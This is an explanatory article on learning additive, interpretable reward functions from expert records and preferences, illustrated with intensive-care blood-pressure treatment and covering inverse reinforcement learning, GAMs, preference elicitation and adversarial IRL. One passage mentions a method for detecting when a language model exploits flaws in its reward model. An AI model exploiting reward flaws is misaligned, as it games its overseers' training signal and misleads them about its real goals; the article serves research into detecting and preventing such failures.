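# Additive interpretable reward models and checking learned rewards against domain knowledge

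## What is a learned reward, and why write it as a sum of curves?

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number for how desirable it is. It comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. The reward for a board game is easy to write down, with one point for a win and nothing for a loss. A reward for medical treatment is much harder to write. Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, to raise a patient's blood pressure, but Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, point out that too high a dose can cause shock. Anyone writing the reward by hand would have to decide how much each effect should count.

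Researchers therefore often have a program infer the reward from people, either from what experts did or from which of two results people judged better. The learned reward is typically a neural network that nobody can read. An additive reward model restricts the reward to a sum of separate curves, one for each measured quantity, so a specialist can compare each curve with what the field already knows.

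### An intensive-care doctor as the running example

A doctor in an intensive-care unit is treating a patient with low blood pressure (hypotension). Every hour the doctor checks the monitors and laboratory results and decides whether to give intravenous fluids, a vasopressor, both or neither. The *state* describes the patient at that moment, including the mean arterial pressure (MAP, in millimetres of mercury), urine output and blood lactate, which rises when organs may be suffering damage. The *action* is the treatment. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action.

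Clinical guidelines contain statements about both actions and states. For sepsis, a common cause of hypotension, the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) of the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) suggest fluids first and vasopressors if the pressure stays low, which describes part of a policy. They also recommend an initial MAP target of 65 in septic shock, with 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older. This target describes which states are desirable, as a reward function does.

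Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *POPCORN*, put real hospital records into this form. They took 10,142 intensive-care stays, divided up to 72 hours of each into one-hour steps, and combined four levels of fluids with five of vasopressors into 20 possible actions. They wrote the reward by hand with a critical-care physician. The reward is 1, its maximum, when the next mean arterial pressure (MAP) is 65 or higher. Below 65 it falls in straight segments, reaching 0 for a MAP under 30.

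A doctor cares about the whole stay and not only the next hour, so the quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) uses 0.98, so a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 82 per cent of its weight; at 0.5 it would keep about 0.1 per cent. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. The study also tried three different rewards for the same task. One scored blood pressure and urine volume at each step, another scored the estimated probability of death, and the third gave 1 for leaving intensive care alive and 0 for dying there. All three are defensible, which suggests that the task itself does little to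 determine the reward.

### Learning the reward from people

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from the records of someone who presumably acts well. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The records list states, actions and next states but, as Kang (2026) stresses in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, no rewards. Their absence makes the problem "inverse". In one of Kang's examples, a health economist studies physicians' treatment decisions to find out how they trade risk against benefit.

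Chang and colleagues argue for learning a reward because a policy fitted directly to the records, though simpler, captures only the doctor's rule (the pressure is low, so give a vasopressor) and misses the purpose (keep the pressure above 65). The purpose still applies in a hospital with different treatments, where the rule is of little use. Their method, counterfactual adversarial IRL (CAIRL), fits an additive reward to the patient states that each treatment would probably lead to.

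*Preference-based reward learning* needs no expert demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to handle tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot perform it, such as controlling a robot with a very non-human body. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

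To turn such choices into a reward, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring scores from pairwise comparisons. If R(A) and R(B) are the summed rewards of two stretches of behaviour, the probability that a person prefers B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each option a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73 per cent chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95. This is much as in chess, where the gap in Elo points gives the stronger player's chance of winning. Fitting means adjusting the reward until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. In the hospital version, a clinician would look at two patients' records and pick the better course.

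### A reward can fit the data and still be wrong

A learned reward can fit the preference data well and still capture the wrong goal. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this on simulated robot tasks where the true reward was known. The researchers used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, fitted a new reward to the labels, and trained a robot on the fitted reward. In one task, the robot feeds a person with a spoon. The fitted reward identified the better movement in 97.6 per cent of test pairs held out from training, but the robot succeeded in only 60 per cent of attempts, against 99 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. In a simpler reaching task, the test accuracy was 96.6 per cent, but the robot succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts with the fitted reward and 83 per cent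 with the true reward.

The feeding failure arose because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most of the training examples, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrank together. The network based its reward on the signed difference, so a spoon behind the patient's head scores better than one at the lips. More test pairs of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake, because the two measures shrink together in those pairs too.

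Recent evidence points to something similar in reward models for language models, which score or compare written answers. Some of these models write out their reasons before choosing the better answer. *R-Align* (2026) examines two of them on three benchmarks and reports rates of "spurious correctness", a right choice with an unsound justification, from 20 to 62 per cent. A language model judged whether the justifications were sound, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

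Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, argue for inspecting the learned reward itself before deployment. They note that training a policy on the reward and watching what it does can take a lot of compute, and that a bad result doesn't show whether the reward or the training was at fault. In the feeding task, a graph of reward against the spoon's position would probably have been enough to reveal the problem, because the reward keeps rising behind the head when it should peak at the mouth.

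### One curve for each feature

Such a graph is only faithful if the effect of position does not depend on everything else. The *generalised additive model* (GAM) guarantees this. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced it by replacing the weighted sum of ordinary regression with a sum of smooth functions. For a reward it reads

$$r(x) = f_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{D} f_j(x_j)$$

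Here x₁ to x_D are the features (MAP, lactate, temperature and so on), f₀ is a constant, and each f_j is a function of one feature. The literature calls the f_j *shape functions*, and this report also calls them curves. Since no term mixes features, a lactate of 4 adds the same amount to every patient's score, whatever their blood pressure. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) also centre each curve so that it averages zero over the data. A value above zero then means a better contribution than average, and f₀ is the average score.

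The curves can take almost any form. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) describes a classical choice, in which each curve is a weighted sum of simple fixed functions, with weights fitted to the data. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) lists polynomials and neural networks as alternatives. Readers can still inspect a neural network inside a GAM because it has a single input, so they can plot its output.

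If every curve is a straight line, f_j(x_j) = w_j x_j, the reward is *linear*. Much of the older work on IRL assumed this form, but it has a serious defect for medicine, where the goal is usually to keep a value in a middle range. Chang and colleagues give the example of body temperature, with a desirable range of 36 to 38 degrees. With a positive weight, 39 degrees scores higher than 37, with a negative weight, 35 scores higher than 37, and with a weight of zero, all temperatures score the same. On a straight line, the score at the midpoint of a range is the average of the scores at its two ends, so the midpoint can never score higher than both. An analyst could use the distance from 37 degrees as the input instead of the temperature, but would then have to know the target in advance rather than learn it from the data.

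This defect may not reduce how well a reward predicts decisions. In Chang and colleagues' hospital data, policies from a linear reward and a GAM matched the doctors' recorded actions about equally often, roughly three times in four. But the linear reward rose with lactate when it should have fallen. Their explanation is that a model forced to fit straight lines to curved data compensates by flipping the signs of correlated features.

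### Two patients, scored by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an additive reward has a constant of zero and two curves. The MAP curve gives −2 at a pressure of 55 and +1 at 75. The lactate curve gives +0.5 at a level of 1 and −1.5 at a level of 4.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 75, gives +1 | 55, gives −2 |
| Lactate | 4, gives −1.5 | 1, gives +0.5 |
| Reward | −0.5 | −1.5 |

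Patient A's reward is higher by 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a clinician would judge A to be in better condition. An intensive-care specialist would accept the direction of both curves.

Suppose a second fit produces the same pressure curve but gets lactate the wrong way round, with −1.5 at a level of 1 and +0.5 at a level of 4. Patient A now scores 1.5 and patient B scores −3.5. A still ranks above B, and the predicted probability that the clinician prefers A rises to 99 per cent. If the clinician did prefer A, the faulty reward fits this comparison better than the sound one. Comparing two patients with equal pressure and different lactate would reveal the error, if the data contain such a pair. Even without one, the specialist can see the error, because the graph shows a bonus for high lactate where there should be none. The objection concerns only the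 lactate curve, and the specialist can redraw or delete that curve without changing the pressure curve.

Something similar happened with a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project in which a rule-learning system concluded that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients did die less often, because hospitals sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Using the rule to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous. The project's neural networks were more accurate than its readable models, but the team decided against using them on patients. The team could have fixed the asthma problem, but it worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to similar data, the asthma effect appeared again, this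 time as one of 56 graphs, which a doctor could remove or redraw.

### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

The usual alternative is to train an opaque model and explain it later. The widely used tools LIME and SHAP summarise how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. In *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022) argue that such explanations can be unstable and often misrepresent the model, whereas the graphs of a GAM describe its computation exactly. Jenner and Gleave similarly argue that a simple model fitted to imitate a complex reward will usually not be equivalent to it. The reader may then approve the simple model while the policy trains on the complex reward.

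The difference is easy to miss when the later explanation is itself a sum. *IR³* (2026), a method for detecting when a language model exploits flaws in its reward, produces a "reward scorecard". An auxiliary network breaks the reward model's internal activity into many parts, and the scorecard multiplies the strength of each part by a fixed weight and adds the results. This resembles a GAM, but the parts are not measurements with agreed names like lactate. An analyst has to work out what each one stands for by reading the answers that activate it most, and the sum only approximates the original score. Repairs are less certain too. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting finished reward models, leaves open whether an edit that stops a reward model from favouring long-winded answers also stops the policy trained on it from producing them.

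Exactness does not make a GAM right, of course. The reversed lactate curve was an exact picture of a bad reward.

### Adding pairs of features

No sum of single-feature curves can reproduce the physician's reward in *POPCORN*, because the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, which is called an *interaction*. When a patient's urine output is adequate, mean arterial pressure (MAP) can drop further before the reward starts to fall, because a clinician worries less about the precise MAP when the kidneys are working.

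Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed a compromise that they named the GA2M. It keeps the single-feature curves and adds terms for selected pairs:

$$r(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

In their example, two curves can represent the function log(x₁²x₃) because it equals 2 log x₁ + log x₃ for positive values, even though it appears to mix the two features. The product x₂x₃ can't be separated this way, so it needs a pair term, which is a surface that a heat map can show with one feature along each axis. To limit the number of maps, the fitting procedure ranks the pairs and keeps only the strongest. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues used 10 of 1,035 pairs.

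It is less clear whether people can check these maps. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that current methods often produce surfaces too jagged for a practitioner to compare meaningfully with domain knowledge, and proposes restricting each surface to a single smooth hill or hollow.

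## Which goals can be written as a sum of per-feature terms?

A reward is a sum of curves if changing one feature always changes the score by the same amount, whatever values the other features have. For two features, take any two values a and a′ of the first and any two values b and b′ of the second. The reward is additive exactly when

$$r(a,b) - r(a',b) - r(a,b') + r(a',b') = 0$$

for every choice of the four values. The left-hand side is the *mixed difference*. It is the effect of moving from a′ to a when the second feature is b, minus the effect of the same move when the second feature is b′.

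Both directions of the claim take one step to prove. If r is a constant plus a function of a plus a function of b, each piece appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels. If the mixed difference is always zero, hold a′ and b′ fixed as reference values and rearrange:

$$r(a,b) = r(a,b') + r(a',b) - r(a',b')$$

The first term on the right depends only on a, the second only on b, and the third is a constant, so r is additive. With more than two features, the mixed difference must be zero for every pair, at all values of the remaining features.

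### Two bad values that are worse together

In an invented example, a doctor's true reward is 0 when blood pressure and lactate are both normal, −1 when only one is abnormal, and −4 when both are. The mixed difference is 0 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, not zero, so no sum of a blood pressure curve and a lactate curve can reproduce this reward.

We can compute the closest additive reward, by least squares with equal weight on the four situations, from averages. The overall average is −1.5. The two situations with normal pressure average −0.5, 1 above the overall average, and the two with low pressure average −2.5, 1 below it. The differences are the same for normal and abnormal lactate. The fitted reward is therefore −1.5, plus 1 for each normal value and minus 1 for each abnormal one.

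| | True reward | Additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Only pressure bad | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Only lactate bad | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both bad | −4 | −3.5 | +0.5 |

The fit penalizes patients with exactly one bad value too much and those with two too little. It is off by 0.5 in every row, which is a quarter of the mixed difference. This ratio holds for any two-by-two table.

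In hospital records, some of the four situations would be more common than others. If 85 per cent of the recorded hours had both values normal, 7 per cent had only low pressure, 7 per cent only high lactate, and 1 per cent both, the least-squares fit would be nearly exact when both values are normal, but would give −2.46 instead of −4 when both are abnormal. Most of the error would be in the rarest combination, which here is also the most dangerous.

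### The same condition in decision analysis

Decision analysts studied when preferences between things with several attributes, such as cars or job offers, can be written as a sum of per-attribute terms. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) applies their independence assumptions, which it credits to Keeney and Raiffa (1976), to rewards. With ten features of five levels each, an additive reward needs only 50 numbers, instead of one for each of almost ten million combinations.

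Writing a goal as a sum of per-feature terms assumes *preferential independence*, which means that two objects can be compared without specifying the attributes on which they agree (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*). For example, if a patient with a blood pressure of 70 and a lactate of 3 is better off than one with a blood pressure of 60 and a lactate of 1 when both have a temperature of 37 degrees, the same must be true when both have a temperature of 39 degrees.

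Preferential independence isn't enough to make a reward additive. In the table above, normal pressure is better than low pressure at either lactate level, and normal lactate is better at either pressure, so each preference is independent of the other feature. Preferential independence concerns only which situation is better, but the mixed difference also depends on how much better it is.

Boutilier (2014), in *CSC2534 Lecture3*, states that an additive utility exists if and only if the decision maker is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each individual attribute the same probabilities. Suppose one coin flip leaves pressure and lactate normal on heads but causes both low pressure and high lactate on tails. A second flip causes only low pressure on heads and only high lactate on tails. Each problem has a 50 per cent chance of occurring in either flip, so an additive reward must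 score the two flips equally. Under the true rewards from the table, the first flip averages −2 and the second −1. A doctor who prefers the second flip because it avoids the risk of both problems at once does not have an additive reward.

### Learning curves from rankings

Experts usually find it easier to say which of two cases is better than to draw a curve. Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos developed a method called UTA (from the French for "additive utilities") that turns such rankings into curves. Sobrie, Gillis and colleagues (2016), in *UTA-poly and UTA-splines*, set it out, and applied to patients it goes like this:

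1. The expert compares some pairs of patients and says which is in better condition, or that the two are equally well.
2. The analyst divides the range of each feature at fixed breakpoints. The unknowns are the heights of each curve at its breakpoints, with straight lines in between. With breakpoints at pressures of 45 and 65, for instance, the height at 60 is a quarter of the height at 45 plus three quarters of the height at 65.
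3. Each judgement becomes a constraint. If A is better than B, the heights for A must add up to more than those for B. If the two are equally well, the sums must be equal.
4. Each curve starts at 0 for the worst value of its feature and may never turn down on the way to the best. The heights at the best values add up to 1, which fixes the scale.
5. Since experts can contradict themselves, each patient also gets two error terms, one that raises the score and one that lowers it. The method picks the curves that need the smallest total error.

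These constraints are linear in the unknown heights, so an ordinary linear-programming solver can find them. A variant called UTADIS learns from categories instead of pairs. The expert sorts patients into categories such as "stable", "worrying" and "critical", and the program finds both the curves and the cut-off scores between categories.

Many sets of curves usually satisfy the constraints equally well. Some versions of UTA return one from the middle of the compatible sets, while others report only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

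Poorly placed breakpoints can prevent the curves from reproducing a ranking. Sobrie and colleagues give an example with two criteria, each scored from 0 to 100. Options with scores (100, 0) and (0, 100) tie for first place, (25, 75) comes second and (75, 25) last. If each curve is a single straight line, the tie forces equal weights and all four options get a total of 0.5. Adding a breakpoint at 50 doesn't help, because each curve still rises by exactly 0.25 between 25 and 75, so the last two options still tie. A breakpoint at 25 would separate them, but the analyst has to choose the breakpoints before knowing which ones will work.

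Sobrie and colleagues replace the straight pieces with polynomials. Cubic curves give the four options scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.46 and 0.33, in the right order. Their method, UTA-poly, stops the polynomials from turning down anywhere by writing the slope in terms of sums of squares, which can't be negative. It solves the resulting problem by semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming. UTA-splines joins several polynomial pieces into one curve. Sobrie and colleagues argue that smooth curves are also easier to justify to the expert, since a sudden change of slope at an arbitrary breakpoint is hard to explain. On a blood-pressure curve, a doctor could easily mistake that change for a clinical threshold.

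The rule that a curve may never turn down is a more serious limit for medicine because, like a straight line, such a curve can't represent 37 degrees as the best body temperature. *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists this rule among the field's strong assumptions and drops it, using polynomials that can rise and fall.

### A ranking is not enough when rewards add up

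UTA needs only *ordinal* information, meaning the order of the cases. A transformation that preserves this order can sometimes make a non-additive score additive. For example, the score xy fails the mixed-difference test, but for positive x and y, its logarithm, log x + log y, gives the same ranking and passes the test.

This also works for the pressure and lactate table. Replacing each reward with minus the square root of its size turns 0, −1, −1 and −4 into 0, −1, −1 and −2. This makes the mixed difference zero and doesn't change the ranking. Given a complete ranking of the four situations, UTA would fit it without error, with a score of 1 when both values are normal, 0.5 when one is bad and 0 when both are bad.

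These scores would still be wrong as hourly rewards. Suppose one patient has low pressure and normal lactate for three hours, while another has one hour with both values bad and then two normal hours. Without discounting, the true rewards total −3 for the first patient and −4 for the second, so the first has had the better course. After the square-root transformation, the totals are −3 and −2, which reverses the order.

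Rewards that add up over time are *cardinal*, meaning that the sizes of the gaps between them matter as well as their order. The only transformations of the score that preserve every comparison between returns are multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Multiplying scales every return by the same factor, and adding a constant to each hour raises all returns equally if they cover the same number of hours. If hospital stays differ in length, adding a constant can change the comparisons, because a bonus for every hour favours longer stays.

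Asking more careful questions about rankings doesn't solve the problem. Auriau and colleagues describe *matching questions*, in which the expert fills in a blank. For example, if an electric car with a range of 200 km costs €30,000, at what price would one with 400 km be equally attractive? In their example, one driver answers €34,000 and another €43,000. Enough answers determine an additive value function up to rescaling and constant shifts. The function looks cardinal, but it only gives a scale on which the ranking is additive, as the square-root version of the table also does. Hourly rewards shouldn't necessarily be added on that scale.

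The Bradley-Terry model partly avoids this because it estimates the gaps from how consistently people prefer one option to another. That works only if people become more consistent in proportion to the difference in reward, as the formula assumes.

One could instead give up numerical rewards. In *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, Weng considers problems where rewards are naturally qualitative, such as levels of risk, and assumes only that their order is known. These rewards can't simply be added, so comparing policies requires another method.

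Adding rewards over time is a separate assumption. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) starts from the standard axioms for rational choice between gambles and adds a requirement that preferences about the future not depend on the past. Under these axioms, each step can add a reward and also rescale the value of everything after it. A plain sum of rewards requires one more axiom, which the paper calls additivity.

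A guideline is more useful for checking how a learned reward ranks states than for checking how large the differences between them are. A target pressure of 65 implies that 55 is worse than 65, but not how much worse, or how the loss compares with a rise in lactate. Someone checking the reward against only the guideline can therefore catch a curve that slopes the wrong way, but can easily miss one that is three times too steep.

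### Asking an expert for the sizes

Decision analysts obtain the sizes by asking people about gambles. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) use the *standard gamble*, in which a person compares a guaranteed outcome with a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. For a single curve, the gamble can involve just one feature. A doctor might compare a guaranteed pressure of 62 with a gamble between 75 and 55, everything else being equal. Suppose the doctor finds them equally good when the chance of 75 is two thirds. If the curve gives −2 at 55 and +1 at 75, as in the earlier two-patient example, its height at 62 should be 0.

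The doctor can answer without knowing the lactate, because in an additive model lactate can't affect the answer. This is a large practical advantage because people have difficulty considering more than five or six attributes at a time, as Braziunas and Boutilier note. Each curve has its own scale from 0 to 1, so the expert must also supply weights that make the curves comparable. For n features, this takes at most 2n judgements about complete cases, each of which differs from a reference case in only one feature. The car example in Boutilier's lecture gives colour a weight of 0.2, the number of doors 0.3 and engine power 0.5. Red and two doors are the best values, so each scores 1, and 280 horsepower scores 0.7. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower is therefore worth 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85.

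Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this approach to rewards in sequential problems. Specifying a reward normally means asking someone to judge the precise quality of many states and actions and the trade-offs between them. Regan and Boutilier use additive independence to reduce that work. They also compute policies from partly specified rewards, because a good policy often doesn't require a fully specified reward. They tested their methods on self-managing computer systems and technology that assists people in daily life.

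*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tries to minimise how precisely a user must state the reward. It asks the user questions, and the answers so far leave a set of possible rewards. A policy's *maximum regret* is the most it could lose, under any reward in that set, compared with the best policy for that reward. The method chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret and keeps asking questions until that regret is acceptable.

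In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier show that an additive reward can be elicited with few questions. They model a system that guides a person with dementia through a task such as washing hands. The system can wait, give increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. The reward is a sum of four terms: a large bonus for finishing the task, a small bonus for completing a step, a penalty for delay, and a penalty for each prompt that grows with its intrusiveness. Because the reward is additive, it has only 12 unknown numbers, even though there are 3,012 combinations of state and action.

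The caregiver answers yes-or-no questions of the form "is the reward for this state and action at least b?" The program asks about combinations that have uncertain rewards and that the current policy reaches often, and it sets b to the midpoint of the remaining range. In simulation, about 12 questions cut the bound on maximum regret to a fifth of its initial level, and about 60 (five per unknown number) were enough to find the optimal policy.

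Real caregivers may find these questions harder than their wording suggests. They need a scale to interpret "at least 3", and a gamble between two familiar outcomes would help set one. They also have to judge each moment separately from what might follow. A doctor who thinks about a pressure of 50 will naturally think of the organ damage it could lead to, but the return already counts the later hours, so including that damage in the answer would count it twice.

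### Terms for interacting features

When features interact, decision analysts can extend the sum in several ways. Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019) compare three in *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria*. A multilinear model adds products of the single-feature values over every subset of features. The Choquet integral, a kind of weighted average, gives every subset its own weight. Both require either that all features share a common scale or that someone specify the single-feature curves beforehand. The third option adds pair terms to the curves, as a GA2M does. It has neither requirement, so they build on it.

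They call an interaction negative when two features together contribute less than the sum of their separate effects, and positive when they contribute more. The interaction in the pressure and lactate table is negative because, when both values are bad, correcting either one gains 3 but correcting both gains only 4, rather than 6. Their example is a computer's processor speed and number of cores, which they say interact negatively because fast processors usually have many cores. That reason is weak because it concerns how often the two occur together, not how much a buyer values the combination. Pressure and lactate could be strongly correlated in the records and still contribute to the reward independently.

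Limiting interactions to pairs keeps the number of terms down. A reward with d features has d curves and d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs. The pneumonia model's 46 features form 1,035 pairs, but they would form 15,180 groups of three. A clinician could read 46 graphs in an afternoon but hardly a thousand heat maps, and a term with three features has no simple picture. Guo and colleagues report that earlier work avoided higher-order terms because they demand more mental effort and computation.

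Their own solution is to mix an additive model with a neural network that receives all the features:

$$U(x) = \alpha F(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x)$$

F is the sum of curves, f is the network, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The curves remain readable, but they describe the whole score only when α is 1. Otherwise, as lactate rises, its curve could raise the score while the network lowers it by more.

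Pair terms cause a milder version of this problem. Braziunas and Boutilier point out that when terms share features, value can "flow" from one to another without changing the total. For example, the pressure and lactate table can be written with a penalty of 1 for each bad value and a further penalty of 2 when both are bad, or as the additive fit from the table plus a pair term that corrects each of the fit's 0.5 errors. Both versions give the same rewards, but the lactate curve drops by 1 for bad lactate in the first and by 2 in the second. The analyst has to say which version the graph shows before a clinician can judge whether a drop is too steep.

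## How is an additive reward learned from records of expert decisions?

Questioning a specialist takes time, but hospitals already have records of thousands of treatment decisions. CAIRL, the method of Chang and colleagues, learns the curves from such records. They selected 9,404 stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, and divided up to 72 hours of each into two-hour steps. They sorted fluids and vasopressors into four levels each, which gives 16 possible actions. Each step includes 29 measurements that change over time, such as MAP, lactate and temperature. CAIRL fits a curve to each measurement, and the sum of the curves should explain the doctors' treatment choices.

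### A policy and a classifier train against each other

CAIRL builds on *adversarial IRL* (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. AIRL alternates between training a policy and training a classifier, called the *discriminator*. The discriminator receives a mixture of the expert's decisions and the policy's, and estimates the probability that each one is the expert's. The policy learns to make decisions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Ideally, the policy ends up so close to the expert that the discriminator does no better than chance at telling their decisions apart.

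A discriminator that can only guess outputs 0.5 for every decision, which makes it useless as a reward. Fu and colleagues raise this objection to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method that copies the expert's policy but recovers no reward. Their solution is to build the policy's own probabilities into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

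Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is the function that the discriminator learns.

In an invented example, doctors give a vasopressor to 80 per cent of patients with a pressure of 55, and the untrained policy gives it to 50 per cent. If half the decisions in the mixture are the doctors', the probability that a vasopressor decision came from a doctor is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62 per cent. The discriminator outputs this probability when e^f is 0.8. Once the policy also gives the drug to 80 per cent of these patients, the correct output drops to 50 per cent, and e^f is still 0.8. The output no longer helps distinguish the doctors' decisions from the policy's, but an analyst can still inspect f after training because it has kept its value.

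Unfortunately, this f is just the logarithm of the doctors' own probabilities. It equals what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage*, which measures how good an action is compared with the expert's usual prospects in that state. A policy trained on it learns to copy the doctors, and nothing in it reveals that they wanted a higher blood pressure. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

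$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

The function g is the reward and depends only on the state. The function h is the *value* of a state, the return the expert can expect from there on. An action is good if it leads to a next state s′ with a higher value. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

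The proof also assumes an imperfect expert who chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's long-run value. For two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with long-run values in place of summed rewards. Real doctors may deviate from this model in more systematic ways. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) favours comparisons between whole courses of treatment, partly because they allow learning from imperfect data.

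Fu and colleagues tested whether the split helps when circumstances change. They learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot that ran forward, then disabled two of its legs. The policy that GAIL had learned by imitating the intact robot failed to move forward and scored −58.8. A new policy trained on the state-only reward turned the robot around, crawled on its hind legs and scored 130.3. Training on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward captured the goal but was a fairly poor substitute for the true one.

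### Rewarding the predicted next state

CAIRL changes AIRL in two ways. It uses a GAM for g in place of a neural network, and it applies g to the patient's next state instead of the current one.

The idea of rewarding the next state comes from Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), who in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* describe a treatment decision as a choice between predicted outcomes. In their example, a cancer treatment shrinks a tumour but causes side effects. A model predicts the next tumour volume U and the next level of side effects Z for each possible action a, and the reward is a weighted sum:

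$$R(a) = w_U\, \hat{U}(a) + w_Z\, \hat{Z}(a)$$

Both weights are negative for a doctor who wants less of each. Weights of −0.7 and −0.3 describe a doctor who treats aggressively, while −0.3 and −0.7 describe one who worries more about side effects.

In a simulation with the second pair of weights, Bica and colleagues' method, counterfactual IRL (CIRL), came closest to recovering them. A version that used only the latest measurements, without the patient's history, failed. They then applied CIRL to 6,631 intensive-care patients on antibiotics. Temperature received the largest weight and white blood cell count the next largest, which makes sense because doctors treat both as signs of infection. But this reward is linear, so it can't favour a middle range of temperatures as CAIRL's curves can.

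In theory, rewarding the next state instead of the current one doesn't change the best policy. Every state except the first is the next state of the one before it, so the two versions of the return differ only by a factor of γ and the reward of the first state, which the doctor can't influence. The choice matters more when learning from records. CAIRL's policy chooses treatments for the same recorded patients that the doctors treated, so the current states are identical in both sets of decisions, and rewarding them wouldn't directly help the discriminator distinguish the two sets. Rewarding the next states can help, because they differ when the treatments differ.

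CAIRL scores a single predicted state. With straight lines, the reward of the average outcome equals the average reward, but with curves the two can differ. Suppose a drug leaves a patient with a pressure of either 55 or 95, with equal probability. As in the earlier two-patient example, let the pressure curve give −2 at 55 and +1 at 75, and suppose it also gives +1 at 95. The average reward is −0.5, but the average pressure is 75, which scores +1. A doctor who avoids this drug because it is risky would therefore appear to be avoiding a good outcome.

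### Estimating what other treatments would have done

The records contain only the outcome of the treatment each patient received. CAIRL also has to predict the outcomes of the alternatives, and a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients would bias these predictions, because doctors treat sicker patients more often.

In an invented example, 250 of 1,000 patients are severely ill and the other 750 are stable. Without treatment, blood pressure at the next step will be 55 in the severely ill patients and 75 in the stable ones. A vasopressor raises blood pressure by 10 in both groups. Doctors give the drug to 90 per cent of the severely ill patients and 10 per cent of the stable ones.

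| Patients | Number | Next MAP | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, treated | 225 | 65 | 0.33 | 75 |
| Stable, treated | 75 | 85 | 3 | 225 |
| Severely ill, untreated | 25 | 55 | 7 | 175 |
| Stable, untreated | 675 | 75 | 0.78 | 525 |

The treated patients average 70 and the untreated ones 74.3, so the drug seems to lower blood pressure by about 4. To correct this, CAIRL gives each record the weight

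$$w = \frac{P(a)}{\pi_E(a \mid \text{history})}$$

where P(a) is how often doctors choose the treatment overall and π_E is how often they choose it for patients with that history. The drug goes to 30 per cent of all patients, so a treated patient who is severely ill gets 0.3/0.9, or a third. After weighting, severely ill patients make up a quarter of both the treated and the untreated. The averages become 80 and 70, and the difference is the true effect of 10.

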